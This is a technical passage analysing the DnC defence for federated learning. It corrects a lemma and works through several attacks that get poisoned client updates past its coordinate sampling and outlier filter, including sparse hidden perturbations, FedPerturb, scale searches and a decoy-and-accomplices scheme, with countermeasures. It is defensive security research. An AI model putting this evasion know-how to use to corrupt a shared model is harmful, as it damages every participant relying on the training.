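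Shejwalkar and Houmansadr took the lemma and its proof from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which describes a method for finding poisoned images in a training set. For each class, Tran, Li and Mądry recorded the trained network's outputs at a late layer for every image, centred them, found the direction in which they varied most, and removed the images with the highest scores along it. When 500 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, at most seven survived this filter in tests on their main network, and retraining brought the backdoor's success rate to within about one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's.

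The same filter failed on raw pixels because clean images vary so much that the poisoned ones do not stand out. It also works only if the attack separates poisoned images from clean ones in the network's internal values. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that produces little such separation. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the 100 poisoned images, although it could flag 135. DnC works on the raw entries of the updates, and randomly sampling them does not amplify an attack.

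Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also credit Sever, a method for robust stochastic optimisation that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2019. Tran and colleagues had tried techniques from the same family on backdoors and found that they could not reliably detect the poisoned images. But both DnC and methods like Sever target attacks that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The constant 6 in the lemma is too small. Along the top direction, the malicious average is further from $\mu_U$ than the benign average by $(1-2\varepsilon)\,|\langle v,\Delta\rangle|$, and both published proofs leave out the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. Without this slip the argument works only for malicious fractions up to about 5%. An example on a single line shows that at 20% the lemma itself is false:

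| Clients | Position relative to $\mu_U$ | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 benign | 0.6σ | 0.4σ² |
| 8 benign | 3.1σ | 9.6σ² |
| 8 malicious | −4.9σ | 23.8σ² |
| 2 malicious | −2.4σ | 5.7σ² |

Both groups have variance σ², and their averages are $\sqrt{30}\,\sigma$ apart, the minimum the condition requires. Yet any cut-off below 3.1σ leaves a fifth of the benign clients outside, and any cut-off above 2.4σ leaves a fifth of the malicious clients inside. The failure is mild, since DnC would drop eight malicious and two benign clients here. When 20% of clients are malicious, the corrected argument needs a constant of about 12.4 instead of 6, which raises the required distance from 5.5σ to 7.9σ. Tran and colleagues had warned that their constants were somewhat arbitrary, and the correction does not change the nature of the result.

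### What the lemma assumes

Under the iid assumption, all benign updates come from one distribution. The lemma can account for differences between clients only through a larger σ², which increases the required gap. Tran and colleagues tested their filter on more varied data by merging cats and dogs into one class of "pets" and adding poisoned images of cars. It removed every poisoned image in every setting they tried. So a spectral filter can still work on varied benign data if the attack stands out more than the benign differences do. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, attacks designed with knowledge of the benign updates apparently did not stand out that much.

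The lemma also assumes that malicious updates come from a fixed distribution with variance at most σ² in every direction, but an attacker has no reason to comply. In the strongest attacks on DnC, the malicious clients choose their updates after seeing the benign ones, so the draws are not independent. They can also split into groups that push in different directions. If the pushes cancel out, $\mu_M$ equals $\mu_B$ and the lemma gives no guarantee, however far each group is from $\mu_B$.

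The lemma further assumes that the server knows the exact mean, covariance and top direction of the mixture. Tran and colleagues proved a version for finite samples, with 10 in place of 6, for malicious fractions below 1/4 and updates of bounded length. It requires a number of samples of the order of

$$n \ \sim\ \frac{d\,\log n}{\varepsilon} ,$$

with a constant that they do not specify. If that constant is 1, a server that inspects 10,000 coordinates with 20% malicious clients needs about 670,000 clients, and one that inspects a million coordinates needs about 92 million. The main tests of DnC had between 50 and 100.

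DnC never uses σ², so the server cannot tell whether the condition holds in a given round. By contrast, strong robust aggregators, whose worst-case bias provably does not grow with $d$, use a known bound on the benign variance to decide when to stop filtering, as *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) explains.

To support the lemma, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured the squared distance between the averages divided by the squared length of the benign average. The lemma's condition instead compares the squared distance with σ², so their measurements show that most of the surviving attacks were small compared with the gradient, but not whether the squared distance fell below $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$.

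### The condition on a coordinate sample

The coordinate sample does not appear in the lemma or its proof. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not work out how sampling affects the condition, but a short calculation shows the effect.

Take a spread perturbation. A random sample of $b$ out of $d$ coordinates contains about a fraction $b/d$ of its squared length. With $b$ = 10,000 and $d$ = 1,000,000, the squared distance between the two averages shrinks to a hundredth, and the distance to a tenth. (For a concentrated perturbation the fraction varies widely from draw to draw and is often zero.)

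What happens to σ² depends on how the benign updates vary. Suppose first that every coordinate has independent noise of variance σ². The variance is then σ² in every direction of the full space, and still σ² in every direction of the sample. The gap has shrunk but the noise in any one direction has not, and the condition becomes

$$\lVert\mu_B-\mu_M\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{d}{b} .$$

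The required squared distance grows a hundredfold, so the distance rises from 5.5σ to 55σ.

At the other extreme, all the benign variation lies along a single direction $w$ that is spread across the coordinates, for instance because the clients' updates point the same way and differ only in length. The part of $w$ inside the sample has squared length $b/d$, so the benign variance shrinks to $\sigma^2 b/d$. Both sides of the condition fall by the same factor, and the required distance stays at 5.5σ.

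Other kinds of benign variation fall between these two cases. Dropping coordinates never raises the largest benign variance, and on average over the draws it reduces that variance by at most a factor of $d/b$. The required squared distance therefore grows by a factor between 1 and about $d/b$. Real updates probably combine a few strong common directions with a lot of noise, and where they fall in this range has to be measured.

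### What fifty clients can reveal

All of this assumes that the server has the true top direction, but the server must estimate it from 50 noisy updates. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* states that when there are about as many variables as samples, the sample covariance matrix no longer approximates the true one.

Random matrix theory gives a threshold for when a real direction stands out from the noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, considered data with variance 1 in all but a few directions. They proved that the largest variance computed from the samples separates from the rest only if some true variance exceeds

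$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{\text{variables}}{\text{samples}}} .$$

For DnC, the samples are the $n$ clients and the variables are the $p$ coordinates that the server inspects, so $p$ is either $d$ or $b$. Suppose that each malicious client trains honestly and then adds the same perturbation, so that its update carries as much independent noise as a benign one. Let $\Delta_p$ be the part of the shift that lies in the inspected coordinates. The true variance along it is $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta_p\rVert^2$. After division by σ², the threshold becomes

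$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta_p\rVert^2 \ >\ \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} .$$

Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Their proof doesn't cover DnC, where the samples are clients and the variables are coordinates, because there are far fewer clients than coordinates. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) covers matrices of that shape, and its general formula leads to the same threshold for independent noise. It also proves that below the threshold, the top direction loses all correlation with the attack as the matrix grows, so DnC's scores become useless. These theorems describe very large matrices, so with 50 clients the change at the threshold will be more gradual.

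For 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and a million coordinates, the right-hand side is 141σ² when the server inspects every coordinate. Dividing by 0.16 and taking the square root gives a shift of about 30σ. With a sample of 10,000 coordinates, the right-hand side is 14.1σ², and the same calculation gives 9.4σ within the sample. A perturbation spread across all million coordinates is ten times as long as its sampled part, so the threshold for the full perturbation is 94σ. That is still less than a tenth of a benign update's typical distance from the centre, which is 1,000σ.

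The threshold rises by a factor of $(d/b)^{1/4}$, or 3.2, not the factor of 10 that the lemma suggests, because a smaller sample also produces weaker chance patterns among the clients' noise. Detection improves quickly above the threshold. The formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that the squared correlation between the clients' projections and the true division into benign and malicious is about 0.8 at one and a half times the threshold and 0.94 at twice the threshold.

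Malicious clients can do better by sending identical copies without any noise, as in the earlier million-coordinate example and in the attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested. As in that example, benign noise alone produces a total squared scatter of about $p\sigma^2$ along some directions. Ten noisy malicious updates would contribute their own noise to the scatter along the attack's direction, and the perturbation would only have to tip the balance. Identical copies contribute none, so the perturbation has to make up the shortfall, which requires roughly

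$$\lVert\Delta_p\rVert^2 \ >\ \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{m} .$$

Both sides are now proportional to the number of inspected coordinates, so sampling makes almost no difference. With the smaller terms included, the threshold is 317σ for all coordinates and 328σ for the sample. A rule that checks for updates unusually close together would easily detect the copies, but DnC does not check for this.

| Distance at which a spread perturbation becomes detectable | All 1,000,000 coordinates | Sample of 10,000 |
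|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 as published, independent benign noise | 5.5σ | 55σ |
| Lemma 1 as published, benign variation in one spread direction | 5.5σ | 5.5σ |
| 50 clients, noisy malicious updates | 30σ | 94σ |
| 50 clients, identical malicious updates | 317σ | 328σ |

Against spread perturbations, sampling therefore raises DnC's threshold by at most a moderate factor, and having so few clients raises it much more. The factor depends only weakly on the sample size. For noisy malicious updates, a sample of 1,000 coordinates would raise the threshold to 5.6 times its value without sampling, and a sample of 100,000 would raise it to 1.8 times. For the networks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained on MNIST and Purchase, which have fewer than a million coordinates, their sample of 10,000 gives factors of 2.5 and 2.9.

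A perturbation just below the threshold can still do harm if the attacker pushes in the same direction every round. If ten identical copies at 328σ survive and DnC drops ten benign clients instead, the aggregate moves by 82σ. A single round of this would hardly matter, because the average of 40 honest updates misses the true centre by about 158σ through chance. But chance errors partly cancel from round to round, while the attacker's pushes add up. If the noise level and the step size stay the same, the accumulated push exceeds the accumulated noise after about four rounds.

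## Perturbations hidden in coordinates that may not be sampled

Zuo and colleagues claim that attackers can easily bypass DnC by hiding perturbations in the unsampled coordinates, and they cite two works in support. One, *A Little Is Enough*, appeared in February 2019, two years before DnC, and its attack shifts every coordinate slightly, so any sample of coordinates includes part of the perturbation. The other, published in 2022 by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two colleagues, is a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks. It came after DnC, but Zuo and colleagues do not say which of its results they mean. Their own experiments do not test the claim, since DnC is not among the four rules they ran and all four of their attacks alter the whole update.

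The claim is also incomplete. Because DnC draws its samples after the updates arrive, even the strongest attacker that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider can only alter a few coordinates and hope that the draws miss them. How well this works depends on how likely the draws are to miss those coordinates, and on whether altering so few can do any harm.

### The odds of a miss

Suppose the malicious clients all alter the same $s$ coordinates. A sample of $b$ out of $d$ coordinates misses any one of them with probability $1-b/d$. If $s$ is much smaller than $d$, the chance that $T$ passes with fresh samples all miss every altered coordinate is about

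$$\left(1-\frac{b}{d}\right)^{sT} .$$

A small altered entry can also go undetected when the sample includes it. By the earlier estimate for 50 clients and a sample of 10,000 coordinates, the shift within the sample is exposed only when it reaches about 9.4σ if the malicious clients add it to honestly trained updates, or about 33σ if they send identical copies. An attacker who does not want to rely on the sample missing the altered entries has to stay near these limits. If a hundred entries are each shifted by 9.4σ, a 1% sample contains one of them on average, but their combined Euclidean length is only 94σ.

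An attacker betting that the hundred coordinates won't be sampled can set each of those entries to 100σ, which gives them a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt{100}\times 100\sigma$ = 1,000σ. If the malicious clients send the benign average in all other coordinates, their updates are as far from the centre as a typical benign update in the million-coordinate example. The table keeps this norm fixed and varies the number of perturbed coordinates, with $b/d$ = 1%.

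| Altered coordinates | Size of each entry | One pass misses all | Five passes miss all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000σ | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 316σ | 90% | 61% |
| 100 | 100σ | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 0.004% | practically never |

When a single pass misses the altered coordinates, the server keeps 40 updates, including all ten malicious ones. If a hundred coordinates are altered, the aggregate then moves by 25σ in each, while the chance error of an honest average is about 0.16σ.

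Five passes reduce the chance that sampling misses all of a hundred perturbed coordinates from more than one in three to one in 150. But DnC keeps no record of clients between rounds, so a client that the server drops loses only that round's contribution and can try again in the next. At 0.66% per round, the attacker can expect six or seven misses in 1,000 rounds, and has an even chance of at least one within the first 105. Each miss also does more damage than it would with one pass, because the five passes have by then removed most of the benign clients.

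Whether a successful attack about once every 150 rounds ruins the model depends on how quickly honest training repairs the altered coordinates. A server that detects the damage can also restore an earlier copy of the model. It could try to prevent repeated attempts by permanently excluding every client it has ever dropped, but DnC drops its quota of clients in every round, even when there is no attack, so being dropped doesn't prove that a client is malicious.

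More repetitions do little against an attack on a handful of coordinates. The server needs 46 passes to reduce the chance of missing all ten altered coordinates to 1%. For a single altered coordinate it needs 459 passes, in which it reads 4.6 million entries, counting repeats, from an update that has one million.

The server would run out of clients long before that. If the passes that miss the attack drop clients independently of one another, thirteen of them leave one benign client on average. Of 46 passes against ten altered coordinates, about 42 would miss the attack and together remove practically every benign client. The other four would remove the malicious clients, leaving the server with no updates to average. Even if real passes overlap more in the clients they drop, a server that keeps only the clients every pass accepts cannot keep adding passes indefinitely.

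### When the attacker can predict the sample

Zuo and colleagues' claim would be literally true if the attacker could predict which coordinates the server samples. Research code often uses a fixed random seed so that others can repeat an experiment. If a deployed server did the same, an attacker with a copy of the code could compute the sample in advance. The malicious clients could then send the benign average in the 10,000 sampled coordinates and any values they liked in the other 990,000, and their outlier scores would be close to zero every time. Repeating the sampling would not help, because five predictable samples would still leave at least 950,000 coordinates uninspected.

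Keeping the sample secret but using it for many rounds is only a little better, because attackers can find unsampled coordinates by trial and error. Suppose the ten malicious clients add 100σ to the same hundred coordinates. If those coordinates have moved by 25σ in the next model the server broadcasts, the server kept the malicious updates, and the sample almost certainly contains none of the hundred. The first attempt succeeds 37% of the time, and after a failure the attackers pick another hundred. Once an attempt succeeds, the attack works in every round until the server changes the sample. If the server draws a new sample each round, a success gives no information about the next one.

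The server therefore needs a random number generator whose output clients cannot reproduce, and it must choose the sample only after it has all the updates. DnC as published meets the second condition, while the first depends on the implementation. Zuo and colleagues' own method has the same issue because it compresses updates with a random projection. They suggest generating a new projection each round to resist adaptive attacks.

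### One very large entry

The attack on a single coordinate is older than DnC. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed that a malicious update can have one entry that is too large by the order of $\sqrt{d}$ and still be close to the benign updates. They used this against Krum, GeoMed and Brute, which all choose updates by distance. These rules came with proofs that training converges, but El Mhamdi and colleagues argued that convergence is not enough. Training a neural network can converge to many poor solutions, and a steady push on one coordinate can lead it to one of them.

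Unlike those rules, DnC sets no limit on an entry outside the sample, but adding norm clipping restores one. The server computes the length of every full update and shortens any that exceeds a bound. For 50 clients and a million coordinates, this takes about 50 million multiplications, against 25 million for the table of inner products that DnC needs anyway, so the extra computation is not an obstacle. Clipping stops an attacker from sending an entry of a million σ and ruining the model the first time the sample misses it. It does not affect any attack in the table above, because the malicious updates are all as long as an ordinary benign one.

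### FedPerturb

El Mhamdi and colleagues' work predates DnC. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested DnC in *FedPerturb* against an attack that alters a small, carefully chosen set of coordinates. Their attacker knows neither the aggregation rule nor the benign updates.

The malicious clients first train honestly and average their own updates over the target coordinates. Each then replaces its entries there with that average, reversed in sign and multiplied by a factor $k$, and leaves the rest of its update alone. The attacker chooses $k$ so that the update becomes $S$ times as long as it was. If $N$ is the length of the honest update and $N_T$ the length of the averaged target part, then

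$$k = \sqrt{\frac{(SN)^2-(N^2-N_T^2)}{N_T^2}} .$$

Jin and colleagues used $S$ = 1.5. If the target holds 1% of the update's length, this gives a factor of about 112.

The attacker's choice of target depends on whether the network has batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it using running averages of their mean and variance. If it has none, the target is the ten biases of the last layer, one for each class. Otherwise, the attacker picks one of the last few convolutional layers at random in each round and targets the 2% of its kernels (small blocks of weights) with the greatest length. For ResNet18, this is less than 0.5% of all coordinates.

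The tests used 50 clients with iid data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack. D marks runs in which the model diverged before training ended, and a dash means Jin and colleagues give no result. Without an attack, every rule reached about 87% with ResNet18, 69% with AlexNet and 75% to 80% with VGG11.

| Aggregation rule | ResNet18, kernels, 20% malicious | ResNet18, kernels, 2% malicious | AlexNet, biases, 20% malicious | VGG11, biases, 20% malicious |
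|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16.4 D | 13.0 D | 37.3 D | 47.5 D |
| DnC | 10.1 D | 60.5 D | 34.2 D | 9.3 |
| SignGuard (signs and length) | 10.0 D | 20.0 D | 47.3 | 70.4 |
| Centered clipping | 10.0 D | 38.3 D | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| FLAME (clusters by direction) | 34.4 D | 87.1 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| FLTrust (compares with a trusted update) | 10.0 D | 86.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.0 D | – | 68.0 | 79.6 |
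| Median | 87.7 | – | 68.1 | 78.8 |

One malicious client out of 50 (2%) was enough to make ResNet18 diverge under DnC, SignGuard and centered clipping. It took more malicious clients to make networks with fewer batch-normalisation layers diverge. Under DnC, VGG11 with batch normalisation was unharmed at 2% and diverged at 4%, and a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, withstood 4% and diverged at 10%.

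Jin and colleagues attribute DnC's failure to its small sample, which they put at 1,000 coordinates, a tenth of what Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used. They do not give the number of passes. Their explanation fits the attack on biases well, because in a network with a million coordinates, a sample of 1,000 misses all ten biases 99% of the time. A sample of 10,000 would still miss them 90% of the time. DnC also did worse than plain averaging on both networks, as expected of a rule that drops honest clients and keeps the attackers. With VGG11 the gap is 38 points, which seems large for an increase in the attackers' share from 20% to 25%. If the server ran several passes, the share would have risen further, which might explain the gap. On Fashion-MNIST with a small network, however, the same attack lowered DnC's accuracy by only about 3.4 points, so altering ten biases is not always enough to do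 much damage.

The ResNet18 result needs another explanation. In a standard ResNet18, 2% of the kernels in one late layer make up between 0.2% and 0.4% of all coordinates. A sample of 1,000 coordinates therefore includes two to four altered ones on average, and about 1.5% to 12% of samples include none. Such rare misses could explain why the model eventually diverged with a single malicious client, especially as accuracy was 60.5%, much higher than under the other rules that failed. They can hardly explain why it diverged within three rounds with ten.

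Jin and colleagues also varied the share of altered kernels in the chosen layer from 0.1% to 50%, and DnC failed at every setting. At 50%, a sample of 1,000 coordinates contains at least fifty altered ones, so the perturbation is not hidden from DnC. The paper does not report how many malicious clients DnC let through or how many it was set to drop, so we cannot tell whether sampling caused DnC, as they ran it, to fail on this network.

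The damage builds up over successive rounds. When the attack enlarges some kernels by a factor $k$, the variance of their outputs grows by about $k^2$. The next round's updates then include a large change in the running variance, which makes them longer and allows the attacker a larger $k$. In ResNet18, the length of the attacked weights rose from 8.4 to 160, and the running variance in the layer after them grew about a hundredfold.

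A length check can fail when the running statistics account for most of an update's length. In the first round, a ResNet18 update had a length of about 20 without the running statistics and about 400 with them. An attacker who may lengthen the update by half can go from 400 to 600, which leaves room for altered weights with a length of about 450, over twenty times that of the honest weight changes. SignGuard rejects updates of unusual length, but it failed here. Jin and colleagues found that even when a defence shortened the malicious updates to a quarter of their length, the remaining factor was still huge. A server that measured the weights separately from the running statistics would detect the jump from 20 to 450 and could easily clip it. When the attack used the biases of AlexNet and VGG11, which have no running statistics, Multi-Krum lost almost nothing, presumably because its distances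 cover the whole update and a 50% increase in length stands out.

### Trimming each coordinate after selection

The median was the only rule that FedPerturb barely affected in every network. It treats each coordinate separately, so malicious entries gain nothing when the rest of the update looks normal. This suggests adding a coordinate-wise step to DnC. It would still select clients using the sampled coordinates, but would then trim the extreme values in every coordinate instead of averaging the selected clients' full updates.

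El Mhamdi and colleagues built Bulyan in this way in 2018. It runs Krum repeatedly to choose up to $n-2m$ updates, then takes a trimmed mean of them. They proved that this reduces the attacker's leeway in a coordinate to the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Here $\sigma$ presumably measures the scatter of the whole update, which would make the leeway about as large as the noise in one coordinate. The proof requires $n \ge 4m+3$, so with 50 clients Bulyan tolerates at most 11 malicious ones.

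Trimming each coordinate before averaging would reduce the error when DnC misses malicious updates. Suppose the server has kept 30 benign and ten malicious updates, and the malicious ones are 100σ too high in a hundred coordinates. Without a trim, the average in each of these coordinates is 25σ too high. If the server instead drops the ten highest and ten lowest values, it removes all the malicious values and the ten lowest benign ones, and the average of the remaining 20 is a little over 0.5σ too high.

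For the trim, the server sorts 40 numbers for each of a million coordinates. This is about as much work as computing the median, which was much faster than DnC in Zhang and colleagues' timings. But the trim works only while malicious clients are a minority of those that DnC keeps. If five passes all miss the perturbation, about half of the remaining clients may be malicious, so adding passes can weaken the trim in the rounds when the server depends on it.

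A bias of half a σ is negligible in a hundred coordinates but not in all of them, and an attacker can bias them all by pushing each one slightly in the same direction. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, measured how many malicious values survive a trimmed mean when the attacker shifts every coordinate by a fixed number of standard deviations. At two standard deviations, the trimmed mean removed 92.5% of the malicious values, yet accuracy on CIFAR10 was 42.9%, against 88.5% without an attack. This is probably because the rule also removes honest values from the opposite end, always on the same side.

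Their own attack combines a gentle push on all coordinates with a stronger one on a few. If $c$ is a mask with the value 1 in the chosen coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the malicious clients send the benign average minus

$$\big(z_1(1-c)+z_2\,c\big)\odot\sigma ,$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, $z_1$ is about 0.25, as in *A Little Is Enough*, and $z_2$ is 1.5. The mask covers 0.5% of roughly 700,000 weights. If the noise were the same in every coordinate, the stronger push would add only about 8% to the perturbation's length.

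To choose the mask, the attacker runs a pruning algorithm, which looks for the few weights that a network needs most. The mask always includes biases and batch-normalisation parameters, which Jin and colleagues also found to be sensitive. Özfatura and colleagues limited how much of the last layer the mask could cover, because large changes there are easy to detect. They report that random masks also work well when they cover more of the network, but poorly when they cover only 0.5% of it.

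The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 with iid data.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Gentle push only | With the stronger push on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 55.8 | 16.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8 | 72.8 | 39.5 |
| Bulyan | 87.6 | 47.1 | 31.3 |
| Median | 88.0 | 45.1 | 35.7 |

Some of these results vary between runs, by up to 16 points for Bulyan under the gentle push, but the drop for Multi-Krum is far larger. That drop depends on keeping the stronger push sparse. When the attacker shifted every coordinate by 1.5 standard deviations, Multi-Krum rejected all the malicious updates and accuracy was 87.4%. On non-iid data, the combined attack reduced the accuracy of Bulyan and the trimmed mean to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Coordinate-wise trimming therefore works well against a few enormous entries, but not against a few thousand moderate ones added to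 a gentle push on every coordinate.

Özfatura and colleagues' main tests do not include DnC. A sample of 10,000 coordinates would contain about 50 of the strongly altered ones, so the attack could get past DnC only if the perturbation within the sample were small enough. Its length there is about 27σ, and the earlier estimate implies that DnC would let through five identical malicious updates among 25 if the perturbation were shorter than about 45σ. But that estimate is probably too pessimistic about DnC, because it implies that DnC would also let through the gentle push alone, which DnC filtered out when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it on CIFAR10.

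## Attacks that work whichever coordinates are sampled

An attacker who alters every coordinate does not depend on which ones DnC samples, because every sample contains part of the perturbation. The malicious updates only need to score low along the one direction that DnC checks. The attacker can keep the perturbation just small enough to pass, or sacrifice one malicious client to make DnC check a direction along which the others score low.

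### Searching for the largest shift that passes

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used small perturbations in the adaptive attack with which they tested DnC. All $m$ malicious clients send the same vector,

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar u + \gamma\, q ,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the benign updates, $q$ is a fixed direction and $\gamma$ is the scale. The attacker wants the largest scale at which every malicious client is still in $I_{\text{final}}$, the set of clients whose updates DnC averages:

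$$\max_{\gamma}\ \gamma \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\{\text{malicious clients}\}\cap I_{\text{final}}\big| = m .$$

Optimising $q$ as well would make the attack stronger, but the usual gradient methods don't work because robust rules such as DnC rank clients and cut the list at a fixed place, which makes the result jump instead of changing smoothly. Fixing $q$ leaves the attacker with only one number to find.

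To find it, the attacker runs a private copy of DnC on the benign updates together with $m$ copies of a candidate. If all $m$ survive, the attacker raises $\gamma$, and otherwise lowers it. Each correction is half as large as the one before, and the search stops when the corrections become negligible. (In the printed pseudocode the first correction is a quarter of the starting value, so the search can never go below half of that value. A first correction of one half solves the problem.)

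In the earlier example with a million coordinates and 50 clients, ten identical copies pass up to an estimated shift of about 328σ. A search that starts at 1,000σ fails at 1,000σ and 500σ, passes at 250σ, fails at 375σ, passes at 312σ and fails at 344σ. After six trials the attacker knows the limit to within about 30σ.

The private copy has to draw its own coordinate sample because the attacker cannot know the server's. This hardly matters for a spread perturbation, since a candidate that passes on one sample will nearly always pass on another. An attacker who wants a safety margin can reduce $\gamma$ by a few percent.

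The choice of direction matters more. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three: the opposite of the benign average, the opposite of its signs, and the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10 with Alexnet, the standard-deviation direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two lowered it by 14.2 and 16.3. Against Krum on MNIST, the direction opposite the benign average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the direction opposite its signs lowered it by 24.1. An attacker can choose among the three by testing them on a small simulated federation built from the malicious devices' own data, because the direction that did best in simulation also did best in the real training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left the search for an optimal direction to future work, so the results of their adaptive attack are a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker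 could do.

On iid data the attack lowered DnC's accuracy by at most 6.3 points. When benign updates scatter about equally in all directions, a large shift stands out in any direction, so $\gamma$ is tightly limited whatever $q$ is. Only a quarter of the kept updates are malicious, so a shift of 328σ moves the aggregate by only 82σ, as calculated earlier. To reverse the aggregate by pushing against the benign average, the attacker would need a shift more than four times as long as that average.

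Honest gradients also limit the effect of a constant bias. As the model drifts towards higher loss, they grow and oppose the bias until they balance it. A bias of limited size therefore changes where training settles but need not ruin the model, even if the attackers repeat it in every round.

The search covers only attacks in which all malicious clients send the same vector and the defence removes none of them. An attacker willing to have one client removed has more options.

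### A decoy and its accomplices

Choudhary and colleagues describe such an attack in an appendix responding to reviewers, who had noted that they left out DnC. Their main attack, HIDRA, targets other rules. They argue that DnC is not a strong robust aggregator because it never recomputes the top direction after removing a client. If all the malicious updates are mutually perpendicular, a filter may need as many rounds of removal as there are malicious clients.

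The attacker flips a coin for every coordinate to make a random vector $b_1$ of zeros and ones, and takes its complement as $b_2$. With six coordinates, if $b_1$ is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), then $b_2$ is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). One malicious client, the decoy, sends the benign average plus a very large step along $b_1$. The others, its accomplices, send the benign average plus a much smaller step along $b_2$.

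In every coordinate either $b_1$ or $b_2$ is zero, so their dot product over any set of coordinates is zero, and the two directions are perpendicular in every sample the server could draw. A sample of 10,000 also contains about 5,000 coordinates from each half, so both steps appear in it.

In a small example of how DnC handles these updates, three benign clients send updates that lie close together, two other clients are malicious, and the server expects two malicious clients.

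| Client | Position along $b_1$ | Position along $b_2$ | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 359 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 439 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Decoy | 100 | 0 | 6,404 |
| Accomplice | 0 | 10 | 408 |

The decoy is so far out that the top direction almost coincides with $b_1$. It also pulls the average to 20 along $b_1$, so the other four clients lie on the opposite side of the average, all at nearly the same distance from it. DnC must drop two clients, and it drops the decoy and B, which happens to lie furthest from the decoy. The average of the remaining three, A, C and the accomplice, is 3.3 along $b_2$, where the benign average is 0. A plain average of all five clients would have been only 2 along $b_2$, but 20 along $b_1$.

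Choudhary and colleagues write that the attacker can increase the resulting bias arbitrarily. If the accomplice in the example moves from 10 to 30, however, its score rises to 479, above B's, and DnC drops both malicious clients. The accomplices tilt the top direction slightly, and the tilt puts their own projections further from the average than the benign ones by about

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{a^2}{r} ,$$

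where $a$ is the accomplices' distance from the benign average and $r$ the decoy's, both measured within the sample. The attacker can compensate by sending the decoy further out. With the decoy at 1,000, an accomplice at 30 survives and moves the average by 10. So the claim holds if the decoy's distance grows with the square of the accomplices' distance, but not if their ratio stays fixed.

In the million-coordinate example, suppose the decoy lies 50 times as far out as a typical benign update, at 50,000σ, and the nine accomplices lie 0.02 times as far out as the decoy, at 1,000σ. Within a sample of 10,000 coordinates, the tilt then shifts the accomplices about 0.37σ away from the decoy. They survive if at least nine benign clients lie even further from it, and about 14 are likely to do so. The server drops the decoy and nine benign clients, and the aggregate moves by 225σ, nearly three times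 as far as in the scale search. At the same ratio of 0.02, the server begins to remove accomplices when the decoy is about 100 times as far out as a benign update. A smaller ratio lets the attacker go further.

Further passes make the result worse because each one finds the same decoy and drops another nine benign clients. After five passes with independent samples, about 11 benign clients remain with the nine accomplices, and the aggregate moves by about 450σ.

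Recomputing the direction after removing the decoy would expose the nine identical updates at 1,000σ, because they would then dominate the scatter. This takes almost no extra computation, since the server can reuse the table of inner products between clients and only has to solve a 49 × 49 problem. The attacker could respond with more directions at steadily decreasing distances, which is why the strong rules repeat the check until the variance is normal.

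### What the test measured

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on 1,000 coordinates of the gradients of a convolutional network being trained on CIFAR10. They made 20% of the vectors malicious and set the accomplices' distance to 0.02 times the decoy's. DnC kept every accomplice at every decoy distance they tried, and the bias grew as they moved the decoy further out. The materials released with the 2021 paper did not include DnC, so they wrote their own version and checked it with one of the paper's authors. The appendix does not give the number of passes.

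The test measured the bias of one aggregation step. No model was trained to the end under this attack, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. That effect depends on the direction of the bias, and a random vector of zeros and ones probably reduces accuracy much less than a direction chosen to raise the loss. But the attack only needs the decoy and the accomplices to use separate coordinates, so the attacker can give the accomplices any harmful pattern on their half. If the bias in every round is far larger than the honest gradients can become, they cannot balance it and the model should fail, but a test of one step does not confirm this prediction.

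### Whether clipping stops the decoy

The decoy has to be far longer than any honest update, so norm clipping could be a remedy. Suppose the server clips every update to a length of at most 1,000σ, the typical benign length in the example, before it computes any scores. Clipping after the selection would not prevent the decoy from affecting the scores. The clipped decoy is 100σ long within the sample and contributes a squared scatter of 10,000σ². Benign noise alone produces about as much along some directions, so a single decoy no longer determines the top direction.

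The attackers could use several decoys. If $k$ of the ten malicious clients act as decoys at the maximum length $L$, the other $10-k$ can go out to a distance $a$ only while their combined scatter stays below that of the decoys, so roughly

$$(10-k)\,a^2 \le k L^2 .$$

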